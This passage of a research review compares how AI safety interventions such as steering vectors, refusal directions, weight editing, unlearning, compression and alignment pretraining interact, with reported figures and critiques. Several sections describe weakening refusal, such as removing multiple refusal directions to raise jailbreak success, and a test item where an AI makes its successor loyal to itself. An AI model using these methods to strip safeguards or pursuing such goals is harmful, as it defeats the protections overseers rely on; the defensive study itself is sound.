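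Cosine similarity with the refusal direction was also a poor predictor. In Gemma-3-4B, its correlation with a vector's effect on refusal was 0.01, 0.24 or 0.05, depending on which version of the measurements Ong and colleagues used. This seems to contradict the strong relationship that Li and colleagues found, but differences between the studies could explain it. Li and colleagues measured successful jailbreaks, while Ong and colleagues scored refusal on ordinary and borderline prompts. Model size could also matter, because Li and colleagues' smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, is similar in size to Gemma-3-4B and showed no relationship either. Until someone runs both tests on the same models, a low cosine with refusal is poor evidence that a vector is safe.

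Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that follows the vector through the network. They use ordinary, unsteered text to learn a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the layer where steering occurs. They also train a probe, r, to recognise each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering vector v on that behaviour is

forecast = (Wv) · r

Unlike cosine similarity, this treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently, so it can predict asymmetric effects. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

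The advantage over plain cosine was smaller than this comparison suggests. Cosine was right on 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and a matched comparison found no statistically significant difference in any model. The new forecast was better at ranking a vector's side effects, and it covers behaviours that have no working steering vector. It didn't predict the size of effects well, because size depends mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes. A developer could use it to choose which behaviours to test first, but would still have to test them.

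The scores are less certain than the statistics imply. When a person rated examples of 15 prominent behaviours, the ratings met the study's standard for agreement with the automated judge for only four of them.

### Reducing hallucination and weakening refusal

Steering a model for accuracy can seriously affect its safety. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a single direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then steered the model along this direction, with negative strengths pushing it away from hallucination.

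| Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench attack success | StrongReject attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Up to a strength of −2, the model lost little safety and gained little accuracy. The next step added 4.6 points of accuracy and raised attack success by 26 to 38 points. The flat top of an S-shaped refusal curve would produce this pattern.

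Mahmoud and colleagues trace the trade-off to shared attention heads. They switched off one head at a time and measured whether this made a wrong answer less likely relative to a correct one. They used a similar test, comparing refusals with harmful answers, to find the heads that support refusal. Some heads were identified in both tests, and steering for accuracy made the refusal heads less active. Suppressing 20 of the shared heads raised attack success.

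The last experiment is good evidence that refusal depends on those heads, but they may not explain the whole trade-off, since strong steering could weaken refusal in other ways. A more direct test would be to steer the model for accuracy while holding the refusal heads at their normal activity, and check whether it stays safe.

Mahmoud and colleagues did something similar during fine-tuning. They found refusal features in the shared heads using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. While training the model on harmless commonsense questions, they removed the part of each weight update that lay in the subspace of those features. Average accuracy was 75.1%, close to the 76.4% from ordinary LoRA training, and attack success on AdvBench was 0.6% instead of 2.9%. When the training data also included harmful examples, attack success was 4.0% instead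 of 55.2%.

Protecting the refusal subspace therefore let the model learn a new task without the usual loss of safety. However, some of the benefit may have come from the 200 harmful HarmBench prompts that this method used and ordinary LoRA training did not.

### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that models have several refusal directions. If they had only one, every method for strengthening refusal from inside the model would have to act on it, and combining such methods would nearly always involve overlap.

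Researchers used gradient descent to search for directions that make a model refuse harmless prompts when added and, when removed, make it answer harmful prompts without changing its other answers. They found cones of such directions, made by combining perpendicular vectors with non-negative weights. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

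Two interventions can affect each other even when their directions are perpendicular (a cosine of 0) at one layer. Removing a direction perpendicular to the standard refusal direction also weakened the standard one in later layers, and removing the standard one weakened the perpendicular one, because the layers in between had mixed the two.

Wollschläger and colleagues use a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one doesn't change the other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer. The researchers found several refusal directions that approximately pass, each usually less effective than the ones before it.

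In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of these directions together made attacks steadily more successful. Removing four or more worked better than removing the standard refusal direction, with diminishing returns after that. Removing several standard directions taken from different layers was no better than removing one. Additional directions strengthened the attack only when they carried more independent information. This was an attack on refusal in one small model, but of these studies it most closely matches the arithmetic of overlapping removals.

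Steering a model along different directions can have much the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each category had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. The paper attributes this to a core of features that the categories share, and finds that category-specific features mostly affect how the model words its refusal. Combining two of these directions would probably have about the same effect as steering more strongly along one.

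Interventions with different effects can combine better. *REINS* (2026) tests steering with one set of features that suppresses harmful content and another that promotes refusal. With only the first set, the model often didn't explicitly refuse, and with only the second, it still produced many harmful continuations. Only the combination gave both few harmful answers and many clear refusals, but it also damaged ordinary performance the most. The researchers reduced this damage by steering only on selected prompts.

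*ALTSTEER* (2026) combines a refusal vector with one that steers towards a safe alternative answer. Llama-3.1 leaked the least harmful content with the refusal vector alone, but rarely offered an alternative. It leaked the most with the alternative vector alone. Applying refusal first and gradually strengthening the alternative vector produced alternatives with less leakage than the alternative vector alone. The two vectors were not redundant, because one reduced leakage and the other added alternatives.

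Attempts to reduce over-refusal show how a shared representation can cause harm that a standard test misses. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that steering made models more likely to answer harmless prompts that look dangerous, and that most methods preserved refusal on ordinary harmful prompts. But the methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to make the models less robust. A developer who tested only ordinary harmful prompts could miss this loss of robustness.

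### From side effects to diminishing returns

These experiments show that changing one behaviour inside a model often changes others and can weaken refusal. The idea that overlap also causes diminishing returns when developers combine two safety methods is mostly an inference. Sharma and colleagues measured overlap and effects on other kinds of refusal, but didn't apply one safety method and then measure how much effect a second still had.

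The earlier detoxification results come closer to showing overlap, because the subspace method removed a much smaller share of toxicity after DETOX than it did alone. But nobody measured how much the directions removed by the two methods overlap, and the toxicity left after DETOX may have been harder to remove for other reasons.

As the previous section described, models trained while a refusal vector pushed them towards refusal later responded less to that vector. But Bhalla and colleagues also tried other ways of protecting refusal during training, including filtering the examples and adjusting the reward, and the original refusal vectors still worked afterwards across four model families. Sharing a target was therefore not enough to weaken the later intervention, and how training used that target mattered more.

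A direct test would measure the overlap between the activation changes that many pairs of safety methods make, and apply each method alone and after the other. It would have to account for headroom and for directions that post-training has moved. If overlap is the cause, the second method should lose more of its effect, measured in log-odds, in pairs with more overlap, and this loss should shrink when researchers remove the shared part from the first method.

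## Editing, unlearning and compression applied in sequence

Most studies that test methods both alone and in sequence use methods that change a model's weights. In the largest, Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined knowledge editing, unlearning and compression in 417 ways. Developers compress most models they deploy, and although compression isn't a safety method, it can weaken changes that make a model safer.

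### How a weight edit works

MEMIT, an editor for facts, treats one weight matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. A pattern of activations k, called the key, represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. The product Wk, called the value, supplies what the model recalls about it. MEMIT uses gradient descent to find the value that would make the new answer likely, then changes the matrix by

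ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of the edited facts, and the columns of R are the gaps between the wanted and current values. C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces and limits how much the edit disturbs them. Kolbeinsson and colleagues spread each batch of 50 edits over layers 4 to 8.

The keys, the gaps and C all describe the model at one moment. If a later change to the model gives the same subject a new key k′, a single-fact edit shifts the output by R × kᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹k′. If the match between the old and new keys falls by half, so does this shift, even though ΔW is still in the weights.

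DINM, a method for editing out unsafe behaviour, compares the model's internal states for a safe and an unsafe answer to the same attack and picks the layer where they differ most. It then fine-tunes that layer to make the safe answer more likely, with a constraint that keeps the probabilities of answers to ordinary prompts steady (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024, *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*). DINM therefore assumes that one layer carries much of the unsafe behaviour. Because it learns from prediction error, it should learn little from an attack that the model already refuses.

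### Scoring two changes in two orders

Kolbeinsson and colleagues use two measures of how well interventions A and B combine. If κ is a score between 0 and 1, with 1 the best, then at a single setting

order-free error = 1 − max(κ(A then B), κ(B then A))

order sensitivity = |κ(A then B) − κ(B then A)|

Order-free error is the error under the better of the two orders, and order sensitivity is how much the choice of order matters. When the interventions are tested over a range of settings, such as several levels of compression, each order gives a curve. Order-free error is then the area above the two curves, and order sensitivity is the area between them.

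When MEMIT edited Llama-3-8B and the compression method Wanda then removed a quarter of the weights, the edit success score was 0.701. In the opposite order, it was 0.946. Order sensitivity is the difference between the two scores, 0.24. Order-free error is 1 minus the higher score, or 0.05. The paper's printed formula for order-free error uses the minimum score instead of the maximum, which would give 0.30, but its text and reported results use the maximum.

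Neither measure compares the combination with one intervention used alone, so neither gives a marginal return. MEMIT alone scored 0.89, lower than its score after pruning. Low order sensitivity can also mean that both orders fail. Gradient ascent combined with fine-tuning edits had an order sensitivity of 0 for unlearning, because the model still answered 47% of the WMDP hazardous-knowledge questions correctly in both orders.

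### Edits and compression

Wanda and SparseGPT compress a model by setting some of its weights to zero, while GPTQ and AWQ store each weight in fewer than the original 16 bits. The main experiments used the base version of Llama-3-8B and questions from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. The table gives edit success when the edit was made before compression and when it was made after.

| Compression | Fine-tuning | LoRA | MEMIT |
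|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Wanda, 45% of weights removed | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.37 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.72 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.79 / 0.44 | 0.58 / 0.21 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.92 |

Compression usually weakened edits, and stronger compression weakened them more. Fine-tuning and LoRA edits survived best when applied before GPTQ but after AWQ or pruning. MEMIT edits were much less sensitive to order at most of these settings.

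The difference between GPTQ and AWQ is hard to explain. Most compressed models have to be decompressed before they can be edited, so Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed them again afterwards. Compression was therefore the last step in both orders, yet edits to models already compressed once with AWQ survived the second compression almost perfectly. The paper doesn't identify the cause.

General tests of ability didn't reveal these losses. With fine-tuning and 4-bit GPTQ, edit success was 0.79 in one order and 0.44 in the other, but accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test was almost the same, at 59% and 58%. Perplexity, where lower is better, was worse in the order that preserved more edits (12.9, compared with 6.4).

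### Unlearning before and after other changes

Before unlearning, the model answered 58% of the WMDP questions correctly. Representation misdirection (RMU) lowered this to 29%, close to the ideal of 25%. RMU worked less well on a model already compressed with GPTQ or Wanda. Accuracy was 45% when 4-bit GPTQ came before RMU and 27% when it came after. When Wanda pruned 45% of the weights, accuracy was 39% with pruning first and 29% with RMU first. AWQ at 4 bits made little difference in either order.

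A low WMDP score after heavy compression doesn't mean unlearning succeeded. Removing 65% of the weights with Wanda, without unlearning, brought WMDP accuracy down to 26% and MMLU accuracy to 23%, so the model had lost nearly everything these tests measure.

RMU and MEMIT combined almost without loss. Edit success was 0.96 with the edits first and 0.97 with RMU first, and WMDP accuracy stayed at 29% to 30%. RMU changed layer 3 and MEMIT changed layers 4 to 8, so Kolbeinsson and colleagues repeated the test with both methods acting on the same layers. The methods still combined well, so sharing layers was not enough to make these two methods interfere. The researchers attribute this to the precision of both methods, which targeted different knowledge.

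Gradient difference, which adds a term to gradient ascent to preserve performance on unrelated text, interfered much more. Applied after fine-tuning edits, it cut their success from 0.99 to 0.32. When LoRA edits to 50 unrelated facts followed it, all the edits succeeded, but WMDP accuracy rose from 26% to 54%, almost back to the original 58%. Gradient difference followed by LoRA is thus a clear exception to Kolbeinsson and colleagues' claim that editing doesn't disrupt forgetting, apart from forgetting by gradient ascent.

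The results for gradient difference unlearning need repeating before anyone relies on them. MMLU accuracy was 52% with unlearning alone, 58% after SparseGPT removed a quarter of the weights, and 35% after 8-bit quantisation, which didn't lower accuracy in a model without unlearning. Differences that large suggest that the unlearned model varied between runs.

### The same sequences on tuned models

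The main experiments began with a base model, so the smaller tests on Llama-3-8B Instruct, Mistral-7B Instruct and Yi-1.5-9B Chat are more relevant to already tuned models. The table gives order sensitivity for edit success, with Wanda pruning 25% of weights and AWQ quantizing to 4 bits.

| Pair | Llama-3 base | Llama-3 Instruct | Mistral Instruct | Yi Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT and Wanda | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
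| MEMIT and AWQ | 0.01 | – | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| MEMIT and RMU | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |

The base model's low edit success in the first row is probably an anomaly, so the row may not show that tuning protects edits from pruning. When Wanda removed 25% of the weights after editing, edit success was 0.70, but it was 0.85 with 35% removed and 0.75 with 45% removed. Removing more weights shouldn't improve edit success. In a separate test that added RMU after the same two steps, edit success was 0.995. At 35% pruning, editing first scored 0.85 and pruning first scored 0.86, so order may hardly matter for this pair on the base model either.

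Tests by Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that whether editing comes before or after unlearning matters much more for the Instruct version of Llama-3 than for the base version, although they conclude that the two behave alike. They applied editing (MEMIT), unlearning (RMU) and compression (25% Wanda pruning) in all six orders. On the base model, edit success averaged 98.3% in the three orders with editing before unlearning and 95.6% in the three with editing after it, a gap of 2.7 points. On the Instruct model, the averages were 95.1% and 82.5%, a gap of 12.6 points.

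The edit scores for one Instruct result in this comparison could be a copying error, because they exactly match those from the corresponding test without RMU. Excluding that result still leaves a gap of more than 10 points.

The Instruct results also conflict with the paper's practical advice, which is to compress first, then unlearn, then edit. That order gave an edit success of 86.7% and a WMDP accuracy of 31.5%. Editing first, then pruning, then unlearning improved both, with edit success rising to 94.6% and WMDP accuracy falling to 27.0%, although MMLU accuracy was 3.3 points lower. A developer can't assume that the best order for a base model is also best for its tuned version.

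Instruct models are not clearly harder to edit than base models. MEMIT succeeded on more edits to the Instruct model than to the base model after pruning (99.1% versus 94.6%), but on fewer after RMU (89.4% versus 96.9%). Other methods may be harder to apply to tuned models. Kolbeinsson and colleagues couldn't find settings that made RMU work on Yi Chat, though they don't report whether its tuning or its architecture was responsible.

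Later fine-tuning can also erase edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes hand-checked examples in which edits with common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last, while edits with rarer answers, such as "Lecanorales", tended to disappear. Losing an edit didn't always restore the old answer. After fine-tuning erased an edit from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", the model answered "London". Some edits that had failed began to work after fine-tuning. An edited model's behavior after more training is therefore hard to predict from the edit alone.

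### Safety edits on tuned models

Safety editing often starts with a tuned model, because such models still fail on disguised requests. In *NeuronTune*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused harmful questions from SafeEdit, a safety benchmark. Adding attack prompts lowered the refusal rate from 47.5% to 10.8%, leaving many failures for the editing method DINM to correct.

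They then used DINM to edit different shares of one layer. The table gives refusal of the SafeEdit attacks (H), refusal of ordinary requests from the Alpaca set (B), and the entropy of the answers to those requests. Low entropy is a sign of repetitive text.

| Share of layer edited | H | B | Entropy (bits) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 2% | 6.08 | 64.4% |
| 5% | 42.7% | 4% | 5.52 | 62.0% |
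| 10% | 82.5% | 42% | 3.76 | 59.6% |
| 20% | 99.5% | 86% | 1.78 | 60.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 1.23 | 0.01% |
| 100% | 100% | 98% | 1.09 | 0.00% |

Editing 5% of the layer raised H by 32 points and B by only 2. Going from 5% to 10% added 40 points to H but also 38 to B. By 20%, the model refused most ordinary requests and wrote highly repetitive text, yet it still scored 60% on MMLU, so testing only attacks and MMLU would have missed the damage.

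DINM's return also varied between tuned models that started with almost the same H. It raised H from 14.9% to 91.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 15.0% to 46.0% on the 14B version. But B rose to 57% on the smaller model and only to 6% on the larger one. Pan and colleagues don't give the share of the layer they edited in either Qwen model, so the edit may have been stronger on one of them. The test included no untuned models, so we can't tell from these figures whether earlier tuning weakens DINM.

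Pan and colleagues attribute the side effects to editing a layer too broadly. Their method, NeuronTune, finds individual neurons that affect how safe or useful answers are and learns how much to amplify or suppress each. Adjusting 2,000 safety neurons and 500 utility neurons in Llama-3.1 gave an H of 83.7% and a B of 7%, while DINM reached almost the same H with a B of 42%. NeuronTune also made the text less varied, and some neurons belonged to both groups, so finer editing didn't remove the trade-off. The safety neurons were spread over every layer, which is evidence against DINM's assumption that one layer is the right target.

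Editing helped little on tests where the unedited model already did well. NeuronTune raised a combined score for appropriate refusal and varied text from 0.660 to 0.722 on SafeEdit and Alpaca. On AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, together with harmless questions from TruthfulQA, it raised the score only from 0.818 to 0.822. DINM lowered the score on AdvBench and TruthfulQA from 0.818 to 0.706, but the combined score doesn't show whether DINM made the model refuse fewer harmful requests or only had unwanted side effects.

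### One method on three kinds of model

In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied the starting model, applying one method to two chat models, three models fine-tuned for mathematics or code, and a chat model with an edited fact. They call the chat models "base", but both were already instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't include an untuned model.

Their method has two steps. First, they fine-tune a copy of the chat model on harmful answers, subtract the original weights to get a harm vector τ, and subtract a multiple of τ's largest entries from the target model's weights. Second, they find the main direction separating safe from unsafe examples in the altered model's activations and steer along it while the model runs. The table gives attack success before and after both steps, as judged by GPT-4.

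| Model | AdvBench | Odds ratio | HEx-PHI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 chat | 19.8% → 6.2% | 0.27 | 42.4% → 11.8% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2 chat, edited | 25.2% → 6.0% | 0.19 | 43.6% → 7.0% | 0.10 |
| Mistral Instruct | 61.0% → 24.2% | 0.20 | 54.6% → 35.2% | 0.45 |
| LlamaMath | 56.7% → 15.6% | 0.14 | 64.2% → 24.6% | 0.18 |
| WizardMath | 79.6% → 37.7% | 0.15 | 77.3% → 20.0% | 0.07 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2% → 51.5% | 0.09 | 81.2% → 65.8% | 0.44 |

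A model's starting safety doesn't consistently predict its gain from this method. On AdvBench, Llama-2 chat started as the safest model and gained the least, both in points and in log-odds, while EvolCodeAlpaca started as the least safe and had the largest shift in log-odds. This pattern looks like a diminishing return beyond what safer models' smaller room for improvement would explain. But the relative fall was larger for Llama-2 chat (69%) than for EvolCodeAlpaca (44%), and on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, Llama-2 chat had the larger shift in log-odds.

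A factual edit can itself reduce a model's safety. When Hazra and colleagues changed one harmless-looking fact at a time with ROME, an editor related to MEMIT, attack success on AdvBench rose from 19.8% to 25.2%. Safety Arithmetic then lowered it to slightly below the level reached when Safety Arithmetic was applied to the unedited chat model. But on the edited models, they subtracted the harm vector only at the edited layer and its neighbours. Testing this narrower version on the unedited model would show whether the edit or the change of method explains the better result.

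The two steps sometimes worked better together. On HarmfulQA, a third set of harmful questions, steering alone raised WizardMath's attack success from 63.0% to 68.3%. Subtracting the harm vector alone lowered it to 42.4%, and adding steering then lowered it to 27.5%. Hazra and colleagues extracted the steering direction again from the altered model, so steering may have helped there because the weight change made a better direction available.

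Safety Arithmetic didn't generally increase over-refusal. On XSTest, the refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 17.8% to 8.7% for Llama-2 chat, stayed at 16.1% for the edited model and rose from 5.2% to 5.7% for Mistral.

### What an edit could add after preference training

ProFS, the method that Uppaal and colleagues propose, tries to get the effect of preference training without training. It takes pairs of toxic and harmless sentences and subtracts their activations. After removing a direction associated with common words, it finds the k directions that account for most of the remaining differences. If v₁ to v_k are those directions, ProFS edits the second feed-forward matrix in the later layers:

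W_new = (I − P) W, where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ

ProFS removes the part of the matrix's output that lies along the toxic directions. Uppaal and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, the first step of DPO also contains these directions, mixed with noise. DPO averages the noise away over many examples, while ProFS extracts the main directions at once. With 500 pairs, GPT-2 medium's toxicity score fell from 48.0 to 37.6 under DPO and to 26.8 under ProFS. ProFS raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, slightly more than DPO did.

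ProFS also tolerates wrong labels, because swapping the toxic and harmless sentences in a pair only changes the sign of their difference and leaves the main directions the same. With half the labels swapped, ProFS had a toxicity score of 28.2, while DPO scored 51.4, which was worse than the untreated model.

Although ProFS is similar to DPO, it could still remove the toxic component of GPT-2's toxic output vectors after DPO, even if ordinary output hardly changed. DPO left those vectors almost unchanged in the experiments by Lee, Bai and colleagues. Repeating the same ProFS projection adds nothing, since removing a direction twice is the same as removing it once.

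DPO could also make the toxic directions harder to find. Uppaal and colleagues' bound on the error in locating them is proportional to the noise divided by the strength of the toxic signal, so the bound would double if DPO halved that signal and left the noise unchanged. ProFS with a fixed k would still remove k directions, even if some now represented ordinary topics. Removing the wrong direction can severely damage the model. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects common words, GPT-2's toxicity fell to 9.9, but its perplexity rose to 94.9 and it wrote nonsense.

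Uppaal and colleagues don't report a test of ProFS on a model after DPO. Their closest test was on Mistral-7B before and after supervised fine-tuning. ProFS lowered each version's average score on seven tests of general ability by about a point or less, but a model that DPO had already trained to avoid toxic text could respond quite differently.

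## When earlier training decides what a later intervention does

Released models differ in many ways at once, so a cleaner experiment is to train several models that differ in only one early stage, then put them all through the same later stage. If the later stage affects them differently, the early difference is the likely cause, though chance variation between training runs can also contribute. Few teams do this, because it often means pretraining several models from scratch.

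### Alignment pretraining before identical post-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other. All four then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO.

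The test had 2,671 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows the share of misaligned choices, with two system prompts for the tuned models.

| Pretraining text | Base model | Tuned, "AI assistant" | Tuned, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
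| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Extra misaligned AI | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Extra aligned AI | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

Before post-training, the model trained on extra aligned text was 35.5 points better than the ordinary one. Afterwards, it was 24.2 points better with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt and 28.6 points better with the plainer one. Post-training closed a fifth to a third of the gap, depending on the prompt. In log-odds, the gap shrank by about a quarter with either prompt, from 2.08 to 1.59.

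The same post-training had different effects depending on the model's earlier training. With the plainer prompt, which is closer to the one used for the base models, it lowered the misaligned rate by 3.7 points in the ordinary model and by 24.0 points in the model trained on extra misaligned text, but raised it by 3.2 points in the model trained on extra aligned text. Tice and colleagues attribute such rises to a mismatch between their synthetic documents, which covered deception and power-seeking, and the safety examples in post-training, which mostly covered toxic content and dangerous requests.

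Adding the aligned documents only in a final billion tokens of pretraining produced a larger reversal. That base model chose the misaligned action 0.9% of the time, far less than the model trained on aligned text throughout. After post-training, the two models chose it 9.4% and 9.3% of the time with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. A developer who compared only the base models would have expected a large advantage that disappeared after post-training.

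The aligned text also helped in scenarios that the documents didn't describe. On another 1,503 questions about such scenarios, the tuned models chose the misaligned action 31.3% of the time after ordinary pretraining and 7.1% after pretraining with extra aligned text. Further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code left the post-training rates roughly unchanged, with no sign of the rebound that elasticity predicts. However, each model comes from a single training run, and the reported errors cover only changes in the prompt. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting in a real situation.

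### The model with extra misalignment text

The model trained with extra misaligned text had the highest rate of misaligned choices before post-training, but afterwards it did better than both the ordinary and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

Their other models complicate this explanation, because misaligned text helped only when they included it throughout pretraining. The base model's rate was 67.2% when they added misaligned documents only during midtraining (the last 9% of base-model training) and 73.5% when they added them in the final billion tokens. After post-training with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, these models had rates of 42.3% and 42.6%, worse than the ordinary model's 33.5%.

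That model also had about ten times as many misaligned documents as the late versions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing them early from the effect of seeing more of them. Its misaligned rate had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in the setup to explain the fall. Early exposure is worth testing, but this surprising result is weak grounds for adding misaligned text to a production model until someone repeats the training with another random seed.

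### Toxic pretraining data and later detoxification

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with toxicity. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's data. They applied the same detoxification methods to each version. Their steering method shifts activations in 30 attention heads that distinguish toxic from harmless text.

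The table compares the model with no forum text to the one with 10%, in that order. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Later intervention | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Safety prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
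| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained with forum text started out more toxic but ended up less toxic with every method. Its higher starting toxicity could explain a larger drop, but not a lower final score.

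Part of the forum-trained model's advantage under steering arises because the same setting affected it more strongly and raised its loss more, so it is fairer to compare the models at a similar loss. On ToxiGen, the forum-trained model with medium steering had a toxicity of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model with strong steering had 19.8 at 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same comparison gives 14.3 and 13.3, so the advantage disappears. The DPO result is stronger evidence for the advantage, because the two models had almost the same loss after DPO and the forum-trained model was much less toxic on both tests.

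Li and colleagues propose that more toxic data gives the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A network with more features than dimensions has to represent some of them along overlapping directions. They define a feature's entanglement as

entanglement of i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a toy transformer with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. A less entangled toxicity direction should be easier to suppress without damaging anything else.

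The researchers trained probes on Olmo's attention heads to recognise toxic text, but they didn't measure entanglement. The probes were more accurate on the model trained with 25% forum text than on the clean model, by an average of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval), and more heads were highly accurate. This is evidence of a clearer representation of toxicity, but two other results fit the entanglement explanation less well. The model's ability to detect toxicity kept improving up to 25% forum text, while toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% and then rose. Strong steering also raised the loss by 0.61 in the 10% model and 0.28 in the clean one, although less entanglement should have made steering less damaging. Steering may have moved the forum-trained model's activations further, so a better test would shift both models' activations by the same amount.

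Li and colleagues also attacked the models with adversarial prompts generated by GCG. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the model trained with forum text. The test used 200 prompts, so this difference could be due to chance.

### When safety data enters pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide another test of whether a clearer representation makes a model safer. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with only safe text, and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. This data included conversations in which an assistant refuses, and harmful web pages rewritten with warnings. For one set of models, it also included a special tag marking harmful content.

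Each model was tested after pretraining, after instruction tuning that was the same for every model, and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of harmless maths problems. The table shows which of these starting points produced the safest model. SafeBeam is a decoding method that generates several candidate continuations and discards those most likely to be followed by the harmful-content tag.

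| Stage | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base | After 20% or 60% | From the start |
| Instruction-tuned | After 20% or 60% | From the start |
| After maths fine-tuning | After about 20% | From the start |

The base model that never had the safety data was the least safe with ordinary sampling, even though its pretraining text was the cleanest. Timing made the clearest difference after the maths fine-tuning, so testing only the base model would have understated its effect.

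Probes separated safe from harmful text best in the models that had safety data from the start of training, especially when the data included tags. These models were the safest with SafeBeam but not with ordinary sampling. A clear representation of harm therefore seems to help methods that use it directly, such as SafeBeam and perhaps steering, but it doesn't stop a model from writing harmful text when no method uses it. Against GCG attacks, however, SafeBeam worked better on models whose safety data began 20% or 60% of the way through training.

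Starting earlier also meant training on more safety data. Sam and colleagues point out that the models with the most safety data weren't consistently the safest, so more isn't always better. But there could still be an ideal amount, and the models that started later may have happened to come closer to it.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data was added but kept the amount fixed. They wrote short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, based on a list of values for an AI assistant. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on them only at the end, then gave both identical supervised fine-tuning. The model trained on them throughout chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 19 points less often. In smaller models trained on a fifth as much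 text, the difference was only about 4 points. Adding the reflections only at the end gave at least as much resistance to jailbreaks, so the best time to add safety data depends on which kind of safety a developer wants.

The early version's advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the later fine-tuning answers expressed the same values in the same style as the reflections, not when they were ordinary answers to the same prompts. Early training had made the model more responsive to that particular kind of post-training.

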